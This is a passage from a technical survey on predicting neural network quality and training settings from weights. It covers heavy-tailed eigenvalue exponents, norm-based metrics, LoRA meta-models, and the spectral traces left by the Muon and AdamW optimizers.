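For a square matrix, that means between 0 and 4, with a sharp upper edge. This is the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. When training adds a strong pattern to the weights, one or more eigenvalues move above the edge as isolated spikes. Many well-trained layers no longer have an edge. Their eigenvalues gradually become rarer as they get larger, which gives the spectrum a heavy tail.

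### Reading the exponent α

The theory describes this tail with a power law. Above some threshold, the density of eigenvalues is proportional to λ^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. The fraction of tail eigenvalues that are more than ten times the threshold is one in ten when α = 2 and one in a thousand when α = 4.

A common way to estimate α is the Hill estimator, which Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, also use. With the eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest, it takes the k largest and uses the next one as the threshold:

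α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ / λₖ₊₁), with i running from 1 to k.

Suppose a small layer has the eigenvalues 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1.8, 1.6, 1.5 and 1. With k = 4, the threshold is 2, and the logarithms of the four largest eigenvalues divided by 2 are 1.50, 1.10, 0.69 and 0.41. They add up to 3.70, so α = 1 + 4/3.70 ≈ 2.08. Suppose a second layer has the same threshold, but its four largest eigenvalues are 3.2, 2.8, 2.5 and 2.2. Its tail is much shorter, and its α is 4.56.

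Martin and colleagues use WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that also chooses the threshold. It tries many thresholds, fits α for each, and computes the largest gap between the actual and fitted cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). It keeps the threshold with the smallest distance.

In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) associate α = 2 with ideal training and α below 2 with overfitting. They report α between 2 and 6 for 80–90% of the layers in large, well-trained networks. Above 6, they say, the tail is so short that α is uninformative.

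To score a whole model, one can average α over its layers, which gives 3.32 for a model made of the two example layers. Martin and colleagues also use a weighted version, "alpha hat", which takes the size of the largest eigenvalue into account:

α̂ = average over layers of α · log₁₀ λ_max.

For the two layers, this is (2.08 · 0.95 + 4.56 · 0.51)/2 ≈ 2.14. The theory predicts that both averages will be lower in better models.

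The weighting makes α̂ sensitive to rescaling that leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged. Multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the second layer's weights by 10 doesn't change either layer's α. But λ_max becomes 100 times larger in the first layer and 100 times smaller in the second, so α̂ drops from 2.14 to −0.33.

### Norms against exponents in image models

Martin and colleagues examined four families of image classifiers in detail. They compared α̂ with two norms and with a further measure, the α-norm, which raises every eigenvalue to the power α before adding them up. Each measure is a layer average of logarithms, apart from α̂. Each cell gives the R² of a straight-line fit to the reported accuracies, followed by the size of Kendall's τ:

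| Family | Models | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | α̂ | α-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88, 0.79 | 0.98, 0.93 | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.96, 0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.96, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.88, 0.88 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93, 1.00 | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.97, 1.00 |

All the correlations have the expected direction, with smaller values in more accurate models. The spectral norm fits best for VGG and DenseNet, and α̂ fits best for the two ResNet collections. Only the collection of 19 models gives much evidence that exponents add predictive information beyond norms. A collection of four models gives little evidence, because even a random ranking would be perfect one time in 24.

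In the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families, the shallowest model is the least accurate and the deepest is the most accurate. Counting layers might therefore rank the models about as well as any of these measures, but the study has no such baseline.

The wider survey in the same paper is harder to interpret. It covers hundreds of public models, but its summary table includes only 108. Martin and colleagues left out architectures with fewer than five models and those where the measures didn't correlate positively with test error. The second rule removes the failures, so the table can't show how often the method works. Its averages for R² and τ are also above 1, the maximum possible value for both.

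The α of individual layers depends on the architecture. In the most accurate ResNet, it stays near 2 until close to the final layers. In the VGG models, it rises from about 2 to about 5 through the convolutional layers, and in the DenseNets it reaches 8. Martin and colleagues suggest that DenseNets have too many connections, which leaves many layers poorly trained. They also advise caution in comparing very different architectures. Because the DenseNets are good classifiers, their high values could equally be evidence against the idea that good models have a low α.

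### A poorly trained language model

The best case for α over norms is a comparison of two early language models from OpenAI. GPT and GPT-2 small have the same number of layers, but OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on more and better data. The table gives layer averages for these two models and three larger versions of GPT-2:

| Model | Matrices | Frobenius norm (log) | Spectral norm (log) | α̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
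| GPT | 49 | 1.64 | 1.72 | 7.01 |
| GPT-2 small | 49 | 2.04 | 2.54 | 9.62 |
| GPT-2 medium | 98 | 2.08 | 2.58 | 9.74 |
| GPT-2 large | 146 | 1.85 | 1.99 | 7.67 |
| GPT-2 XL | 194 | 1.86 | 1.92 | 7.17 |

GPT is the worst model in the table but looks like the best by all three measures, because many of its matrices have unusually small spectral norms. Martin and colleagues call this scale collapse. The unweighted α ranks GPT and GPT-2 small correctly, with a lower average for GPT-2 small, the better model. It reaches 12 in some GPT layers but never exceeds 6 in GPT-2 small.

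Average α does not separate the larger GPT-2 models, though. It is 3.82 for medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for XL. The larger models also have more layers with an unusually high α. Martin and colleagues think this means these models could absorb more training data. As with the DenseNets, they attribute high values in a good model to hidden undertraining. Explaining high values this way makes the theory hard to refute with this kind of evidence.

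### Translation models and public Transformers

Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, tested 28 generalization metrics on language models. They first trained 360 Transformers to translate German into English, varying the amount of data, learning rate, width and depth. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures their overlap with human reference translations.

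They divide spectral measures into two kinds. Scale measures, such as norms, depend on how large the weights are. Shape measures, such as α, depend on how the eigenvalues are distributed. Since many of the 360 models had no clear power-law tail, the team also fitted an exponential curve, and a power law with an exponential cutoff,

density ∝ λ^(−β) e^(−cλ).

Over the course of each model's training, shape measures tracked BLEU better than norms did. The exponential fit had the highest median rank correlation. Norms mostly tracked the generalization gap, and their correlation with BLEU often had the wrong sign.

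The shape measures were most reliable for well-tuned models. Among the best models for each amount of data, a heavier tail went with a higher BLEU score, but the relationship could reverse among badly tuned models. Adding models trained at either of two very high learning rates reversed the trend across the whole collection.

Yang and colleagues then applied the measures to 51 public Transformers, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Shape measures again did better than norms, but none had a particularly strong rank correlation. In a set of 24 small BERT models with varying width and depth, the fitted cutoff c correctly ranked wider models as better, but it also ranked shallower models as better, which was wrong. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which measures the quality of the fit, gave the correct trend for both width and depth.

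The test on public models relied on the assumption that larger and deeper models in a family are better. It therefore measures how well a spectral measure agrees with model size, which is known without computing a spectrum. It can't show whether a spectral measure would identify a small model that is unusually good for its size.

### Opposite trends within and between groups

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, studied about 150 models from the 2020 generalization competition. The models fall into groups whose members have the same depth and differ mainly in batch size, dropout and weight decay. Among the models trained on SVHN, average α falls as accuracy rises within every group, as the theory predicts, but it rises with accuracy when all the groups are pooled. The spectral norm rises with accuracy within the groups and falls with it when they are pooled.

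Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It can occur here because depth affects both accuracy and the spectral measures, and the effect of depth can outweigh the trend within each group.

The table gives Kendall's τ between each measure and test accuracy. Theory predicts negative values in every column:

| Group | Models | Spectral norm | Average α | α̂ | Distance from power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
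| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 0xx | 0.41 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, weight decay | 1xx | 0.73 | −0.48 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, no decay | 2xx | 0.73 | −0.52 | 0.70 | −0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers, weight decay | 5xx | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers, no decay | 6xx | 0.59 | −0.32 | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 7xx | 0.61 | −0.51 | −0.06 | −0.58 |
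| SVHN, 7 layers | 6xx | 0.36 | −0.25 | −0.14 | −0.25 |
| SVHN, 10 layers, one batch size | 9xx | 0.47 | −0.87 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| SVHN, 10 layers, varied batch size | 10xx | 0.60 | −0.67 | −0.38 | −0.67 |
| SVHN, 13 layers | 2xx | 0.01 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.83 |

(The second column gives the competition's labels.)

The correlation for average α has the expected sign in all ten groups, though it is weak in some. The correlation for the spectral norm has the wrong sign in all ten.

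Martin and Mahoney argue that α̂ works well on public models because it combines the two measures, with the norm capturing differences in architecture and α capturing differences in training. On SVHN, α̂ removes the paradox. On CIFAR-10, however, it does not help compare models within a group, since five of the six correlations are close to zero and the sixth is strongly in the wrong direction. Combining two measures with opposite trends can cancel the useful signal as well as the misleading one.

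### Matrix shape and the fitting range

A layer's α can change for reasons unrelated to training, such as the shape of its weight matrix. For a random square matrix with entries of variance 1, the eigenvalues of X range from 0 to 4. The final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 has 512 × 100 weights, and for a random matrix of that shape the eigenvalues of X range only from 0.31 to 2.08. The narrower spectrum makes α larger, so a long, thin layer can look undertrained when it is not.

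Hu and colleagues correct for this by cutting every matrix into overlapping blocks with the same ratio of height to width, then fitting α to the pooled eigenvalues of the blocks. They tested the method in an existing training procedure that gives layers with a higher α a higher learning rate. The procedure normally skips layers with extreme shapes, and including them lowered the accuracy of a VGG19 network from 74.2% to 73.2%. When α was measured on the blocks instead, including those layers left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

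The choice of threshold matters too. Here are three estimates for the nine example eigenvalues:

| Eigenvalues in the tail (k) | Threshold | α |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.64 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.08 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.93 |

By Martin and Hinrichs's guide, the layer is close to ideal with k = 4 and overfitted with k = 8. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, which makes the estimates steadier, but k still has to be chosen. Martin and Hinrichs show a VGG19 layer where two quite different thresholds fit almost equally well.

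*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem for language models. Changing the ends of the fitted range can change α while the concentration of the spectrum stays almost the same. The paper therefore uses α only as a rough guide for selecting layers, and otherwise computes the participation ratio from the whole spectrum:

r = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

This is roughly the number of eigenvalues that make up most of the total, and calculating it doesn't require a threshold. For the nine eigenvalues above, r is 5.8.

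It is also uncertain whether the tails follow a power law at all. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) found that a power law fits one attention matrix better than an exponential does throughout training, but an exponential is a weak alternative to test against. The paper notes that no test can reliably tell a power law from a log-normal distribution without an exceptionally large sample, and it relies on earlier work to justify choosing a power law. Another study found no power laws in weight matrices. Martin and Hinrichs reply that it probably missed them because it didn't fit α and the threshold together.

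This weakens claims about particular values of α, such as α = 2, but α can still be useful for ranking models. A slope can summarize a curve well even if the curve isn't exactly a power law, as long as everyone measures it the same way.

### How much the theory explains

Martin and Hinrichs try to derive α and α̂ from statistical physics. They treat a trained layer as a "teacher" and average over imagined "student" layers with a similar spectrum. They define the layer's quality as the expected overlap between student and teacher, and multiply the layer qualities to get the quality of the whole network.

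Martin and Hinrichs call the theory semi-empirical because it takes the measured spectrum as an input and makes several assumptions. One is that the layers are independent, which they call "clearly a mathematical convenience". Two others are that the useful part of a layer lies in the tail of its spectrum, and that the eigenvalues in this tail, suitably normalized, multiply to 1. They tested these assumptions on a three-layer perceptron and report that the last two hold best when α is just above 2. This agreement supports the theory, since the product condition doesn't use the fitted exponent α.

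The special role of α = 2 has a weaker basis. The theory compares trained layers with random matrices whose entries are independent and heavy-tailed. If the entries have a density proportional to 1/r^(μ+1), the spectrum of a very large matrix has

α = μ/2 + 1.

The variance of the entries becomes infinite at μ = 2, where α is also 2. But the entries of trained matrices are not heavy-tailed, as Martin and Hinrichs acknowledge. They attribute the heavy-tailed spectrum to correlations between the weights. They also justify the boundary at α = 2 on the grounds that the eigenvalues have infinite variance below it. But for a density proportional to λ^(−α), the variance is already infinite below α = 3, and the mean becomes infinite at α = 2.

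Most of the support for the theory comes from a small group of researchers. Martin, whose consulting firm holds the copyright to WeightWatcher, co-wrote the 2020 survey, the competition analysis, the study of translation models and the 2025 theory.

### Spectra as a guide to pruning language models

Recent tests on language models often use α to compare layers within one model. Pruning is a good example. It removes weights to make a model smaller, and a method called AlphaPruning removes more of them from layers with a higher α. Hu and colleagues compared the ordinary α with their shape-corrected version on two Llama models. The table gives perplexity, which is lower for models that predict text better:

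| Model, share removed, pruning method | Ordinary α | Shape-corrected α |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, 70%, Wanda | 24.3 | 22.6 |
| Llama 7B, 80%, SparseGPT | 96.0 | 79.4 |
| Llama 13B, 70%, SparseGPT | 13.3 | 13.1 |
| Llama 13B, 80%, SparseGPT | 47.6 | 41.4 |

The correction helps most when pruning is severe, although a model with a perplexity of 79 is still badly damaged. The gain also depends on block size. For the second row of the table, blocks of 500 × 500 gave perplexities between 88 and 99, hardly better than no correction.

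These results suggest that α carries some information about which layers can lose weights, but they don't show that a lower average α identifies the better of two language models. For comparing models, Martin and Hinrichs now say that the distance from a power law is often a better measure than α in large Transformers, which agrees with what Yang and colleagues found for the small BERT models.

### Public models compared with controlled zoos

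Some ideas can be tested on public models but not on small zoos. The hidden layers in the Small CNN Zoo have 16 × 16 weights for each filter position, which gives only 16 eigenvalues, far too few to fit the tail of their distribution, while GPT-2's matrices have at least 768 eigenvalues. Public models also come from developers with different goals and training methods, so a pattern that holds across them isn't caused by one team's settings.

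Controlled zoos are much better than public models for finding out why a measure works. Unterthiner and colleagues could test their predictors on 15,000 networks per dataset, with randomly drawn settings, while the largest image family in the detailed comparison above has 19 models. Public models also differ in size, data and age all at once. Comparing models of the same size would help, and so would checking whether α improves a prediction that already uses the number of weights, the amount of data and the release date.

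Developers also tend to publish their successes, so public collections contain few poorly trained models. The 360 translation models are an exception, since they include many, and among them the shape measures could rank worse models above better ones. Someone who downloads an undocumented model usually doesn't know whether its developers tuned it well, and so can't tell whether a low α is a good sign.

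## Performance and training traces in language models and public checkpoints

Almost no one can afford to train thousands of large language models just to fit a meta-model. Some researchers have instead learned from models that other people published, and others have studied small fine-tuning updates to one shared model, which take little compute to produce. Meta-models predict performance very accurately from these updates. There is much less evidence that training settings can be predicted from weights. The choice of optimizer measurably changes a language model's weight spectra, but there seems to be no tested method for identifying a released model's optimizer.

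### An encoder trained on Hugging Face models

*Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* trains an encoder on 2,000 vision models downloaded from Hugging Face, with 171 billion weights in total. About 42% are transformers and 22% are convolutional networks, but 31% have names that don't indicate their architecture. Half seem to have been trained on versions of ImageNet, and the other half come with no information about their training data.

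Like SANE, on which it is based, the encoder learns by compressing weights and rebuilding them. The main obstacle was that typical weight sizes differ between layers. An error of 0.01 is serious in a layer whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, but negligible in one whose standard deviation is 1. SANE corrects for this with statistics for each layer across the whole zoo, so every network must have the same layers. The new version computes the correction from the weights it is processing.

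To test the encoder, the team fitted linear models that predict accuracy from its summaries. The test networks were ResNet-18s from existing laboratory zoos, saved at seven points between epochs 1 and 25. These are the R² scores for test accuracy:

| Encoder trained on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10 | 0.917 | 0.956 | 0.950 |
| ResNet-18s for CIFAR-100 | 0.927 | 0.962 | 0.957 |
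| Hugging Face models | 0.694 | 0.916 | 0.903 |

The training runs in these zoos differ only in random seed, so training stage is again a likely shortcut for predicting accuracy. Suppose average accuracy varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 10 points, and accuracy at each checkpoint varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. The epoch alone would then predict accuracy with an R² of 100/104 ≈ 0.96. The Hugging Face encoder predicts the epoch with an R² of 0.90 to 0.97, which is accurate enough to use this shortcut.

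The test also doesn't show whether the encoder can predict the accuracy of the public models. That would require reliable accuracy measurements for each model on comparable data. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* instead trains new model zoos with varied settings, but its networks are still far smaller than most current language models.

### Why updates to a shared model are easier to compare

Many public language models are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models. A popular way to fine-tune cheaply is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns an update made from two thin matrices:

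W → W + UVᵀ.

If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the update has rank 8, U and V contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

Fine-tuning updates to the same base model are easier to compare than whole models because their neurons come in the same order. The fifth neuron of a layer, for example, starts out the same in every fine-tuned copy, and reordering the update without reordering the base would change what the model computes. The base weights are also identical in all copies, so any difference in performance must come from the updates.

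But U and V have their own symmetry. For any invertible matrix R, replacing U with UR and V with V(R⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product unchanged, like the change of basis in an attention head. For example, U = (3, 4) and V = (0, 2) give the same update as U = (30, 40) and V = (0, 0.2).

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity before the meta-model reads anything. They rewrite each update as a sum of components,

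UVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each component has a size σ (a singular value), an output direction u and an input direction v. Both versions in the example become σ = 10, u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0, 1). The full matrix never has to be computed. QR decomposition splits each thin matrix into perpendicular directions and a small square matrix, U = Q_U R_U and V = Q_V R_V, and the singular values of R_U R_Vᵀ are those of the whole update. A transformer then reads the components of all the updated matrices.

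### Performance predictions from LoRA updates

Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, fine-tuned Qwen2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, 2,000 times on science questions from the ARC benchmark. Each run used a random selection of 19 question sources and random hyperparameters. Their meta-models predicted three things on held-out updates:

| Input to the meta-model | Validation loss (R²) | ARC-Challenge accuracy (R²) | Which sources were used |
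|---|---|---|---|
| U and V, flattened | 0.113 | 0.107 | 51.6% |
| U and V, rotated to match a template | 0.821 | 0.965 | 55.0% |
| Singular values of UVᵀ | 0.999 | 0.983 | 55.1% |
| All entries of UVᵀ | 0.987 | 0.981 | 62.5% |
| U and V, through equivariant layers (GL-net) | 0.998 | 0.987 | 60.5% |

An ordinary neural network learns almost nothing from the raw factors but predicts very well from their product. The network has no built-in permutation symmetry, so its success on the product supports the idea that neuron order hardly matters when all models share a base model.

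The singular values alone predict accuracy almost perfectly, which is a little suspicious because they don't determine what the update does. Reversing the sign of U leaves them unchanged but reverses the update, which could ruin the model. As with layer statistics, the prediction works only because training doesn't produce such updates. The singular values measure the update's size, which depends on settings such as the learning rate. A meta-model could therefore score well by detecting runs that changed the base model too much or too little. The comparison doesn't test this possibility with a baseline that receives the hyperparameters.

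*W2T* predicts the accuracy of fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Easy. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.990 with the true accuracies, compared with 0.928 for GL-net and 0.719 for an ordinary network applied to the raw factors. Its advantage over GL-net in ranking the models is small, with a Spearman correlation of 0.954 against 0.942.

*W2T* and GL-net differ mainly in a few large errors. The average error is 0.32 points for *W2T* and 0.43 for GL-net, but the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is 0.67 for *W2T* and 1.90 for GL-net. The scores imply that the true accuracies have a standard deviation of roughly 5 points, yet the ordinary network, which leaves about half the variance unexplained, is off by only 1.3 points on average. Most of the fine-tuned models must therefore have nearly the same accuracy, with a few far from the rest.

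Both teams trained the updates themselves, and each accuracy predictor works on one base model and one kind of task. Someone who wants to rate downloaded updates would first need many comparable ones with measured performance. After that, each prediction takes very little compute. Putterman and colleagues needed less than a second to prepare each update in a timing test with matrices the size of those in the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion weights).

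### Traces of the fine-tuning data

The same meta-models are much worse at identifying what a language model was fine-tuned on, as the last column of the table shows. The training data of image generators is easier to identify. GL-net used updates to Stable Diffusion to recognise which of ten image classes were in the training data, with 90% accuracy.

The weights also contain information about the amount of training data. In the same collection, predictions from the singular values gave the correct number of classes in the training images in 73% of cases, compared with 47% for GL-net. However, all the runs used the same hyperparameters. If the learning rate were unknown, a large update could result from either more data or bigger steps.

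Work on fully trained language models is more recent. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) predicts the mixture of text sources a small model was trained on and detects which weights fine-tuning changed. It halves the error of earlier graph metanetworks in detecting changed weights, but describes its models as small-scale stand-ins for the real problem. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mixture of data used to fine-tune released models, using their weights before and after fine-tuning and a small set of probing examples.

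### How Muon changes the spectrum

For pretraining settings, the clearest trace in large language models comes from the optimizer Muon. AdamW, the usual choice before it, is Adam with weight decay applied separately, and it scales every weight's step individually. Muon treats the whole weight matrix as one object. It averages recent gradients into a matrix B, decomposes it as B = UΣVᵀ (where U and V now hold the singular vectors of B), and applies

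ΔW ∝ −UVᵀ.

The update keeps B's directions but sets all its singular values to 1. Computing the decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon uses a shortcut that *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains. A polynomial such as 1.5B − 0.5BBᵀB changes each singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³ without changing the directions. Applying it repeatedly to a singular value of 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Muon's polynomial has an extra fifth-power term, but it works the same way and needs only matrix multiplications.

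A common measure of how evenly a matrix spreads its strength over directions is the stable rank,

(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²) / σ₁²,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. Singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.03, and four equal ones give 4.

Even updates don't guarantee even weights. The matrices

[1 0; 0 1] and [1 0; 0 −1]

both have two singular values of 1, but their sum has singular values of 2 and 0. Whether Muon leaves a trace in the final weights therefore has to be measured.

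Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained GPT-2 small on the same text with Muon and with AdamW. The stable rank, averaged over the linear layers, was 114.7 with Muon and 65.8 with AdamW. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) also found a higher stable rank with Muon in the query, key and value matrices of another small language model, throughout pretraining. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) reported a visible difference in a Llama model with 0.5 billion weights.

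Experiments with partial versions of Muon in *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) suggest that the weight spectrum stays flat because Muon prevents the largest singular values from dominating the update. This also makes α harder to interpret as a sign of model quality, since two models' spectra can differ just because their developers used different optimizers.

### A group difference is not yet a classifier

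Finlayson (2026) listed inferring a language model's optimizer as "not yet researched" in *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, an April lecture at the University of Southern California. He suggested looking for models whose singular values vary little. Classifiers had recognised the optimizers of small image networks since 2020, but no equivalent for language models appears to have followed the lecture.

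The GPT-2 result shows that two models differ. A classifier also needs a threshold and a known error rate on models from other developers. A threshold of 90 would separate the two GPT-2 averages, but it would probably fail elsewhere for several reasons:

- *Width.* If stable rank grows in proportion to width, an AdamW model twice as wide as GPT-2 small would average about 132, more than the Muon model.
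- *Training length.* By the Marchenko–Pastur formula, an untrained 768 × 768 matrix has a stable rank of about 768/4 = 192. An AdamW model that trained only briefly could therefore look as if it came from Muon.
- *Data.* In small experiments in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), AdamW's stable rank collapsed on Shakespeare's text but not on CIFAR-10 images. Muon preserved it on both.
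- *Other optimizers.* *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) explains that SOAP and Shampoo also reduce the dominance of large singular directions, so a flat spectrum needn't mean Muon.

A convincing test would fit the classifier on models with known optimizers, then apply it to new model families, with width, training length and data varying in both groups.

A method for predicting training settings from weights would also have to beat an informed guess. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the leading open mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their weights for each word) released since 2025 with published recipes use Muon for most of their matrices, with a weight decay of around 0.1. Anyone who knows this can guess the optimizer of a similar new model without examining its weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026)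 raises the same problem for language models asked to interpret weights, since they may guess the training data correctly by using prior information about public datasets.

### Weight scale under AdamW

The overall size of the weights is another possible trace. Ding (2026), in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*, studied why it typically grows during training, overshoots and then shrinks a little. With learning rate η, weight decay λ and Adam's scaled gradient û, one step is

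W_new = W − ηû − ηλW.

Squaring this and leaving out negligible terms gives the change in the sum of squared weights:

Δ‖W‖² = −2η⟨W, û⟩ + η²‖û‖² − 2ηλ‖W‖².

The first term, which Ding calls alignment, is positive when updates push weights further in the direction they already point. The second comes from the size of the step and is always positive, and the third is the shrinkage from weight decay. For a single weight of 0.1 that an update increases by 0.001, with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the alignment term is 0.0002, the step term is 0.000001 and the decay term is −0.0000002.

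Ding trained a model with the design of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and recorded the optimizer's internal values. This is how the absolute sizes of the three terms compare:

| Training step | Alignment | Step size | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 93.1% | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| 5,000 | 88.7% | 4.3% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 78.9% | 3.7% | 17.5% |
| 20,000 | 49.9% | 1.5% | 48.6% |

The weights stop growing when alignment and decay balance. Over the first 5,000 steps, alignment made up 88% to 94% of the total for all four random seeds.

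Public releases don't usually include the optimizer's internal values, but some include checkpoints. Ding fits a smooth curve through each weight's saved values and uses the curve to estimate the individual training steps. With checkpoints 250 to 1,000 steps apart, this recovers about 92% to 94% of the alignment term, roughly twice as much as comparing neighbouring checkpoints. On the published Pythia-70M checkpoints, the method reproduces the rise and fall of the weight scale, which peaks near step 30,000.

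This recovers part of the training dynamics, but not the settings. Calculating û requires already knowing η and λ. The final weight scale does not identify them either, because in the long run it tends towards a value proportional to √(η/λ), which is the same for η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01 as for η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.001. Ding noticed that the peak also depended on how coherent the training text was, and *Data Predictability Shapes Weibull Weight-Scale Growth in Transformer Training* (2026) follows this up with deliberately corrupted text.

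### What an outsider could infer today

Public weights carry stable traces of their origin. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares models by how evenly the singular values of one type of matrix are spread at different depths. On a scale from 0 to 1, nine pairs with a shared origin scored at least 0.97, and 14 unrelated pairs scored at most 0.23. But the test can identify whether two models share an origin without revealing any setting that produced them.

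For someone with only the released files and public information, a reasonable judgement would be:

| Question | What it takes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a fine-tuned version of a particular model? | The weights of both | High |
| Which weights did fine-tuning change? | The exact base model, to subtract | Very high |
| How much data did a LoRA update use? | Many updates to the same base with known data and similar settings | Moderate |
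| Was the model pretrained with Muon or AdamW? | Similar models with known optimizers | Low |
| What were the learning rate, weight decay and batch size? | No tested method for a single released model | Very low |

Confidence about the optimizer could rise quickly, because several developers have named the optimizer they used and their models could serve as test cases. Confidence about the settings in the last row is harder to raise, because different combinations of them can produce nearly the same weights.

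A series of checkpoints would allow a rough check of the learning rate a developer claims to have used. Adam normally moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, apart from weight decay. If a weight changes by 0.05 over 1,000 steps, the average learning rate was probably at least 0.00005, so a claimed rate of 0.00001 would be hard to believe. A single final checkpoint isn't enough for this check, because it doesn't show the starting weights or the number of training steps.
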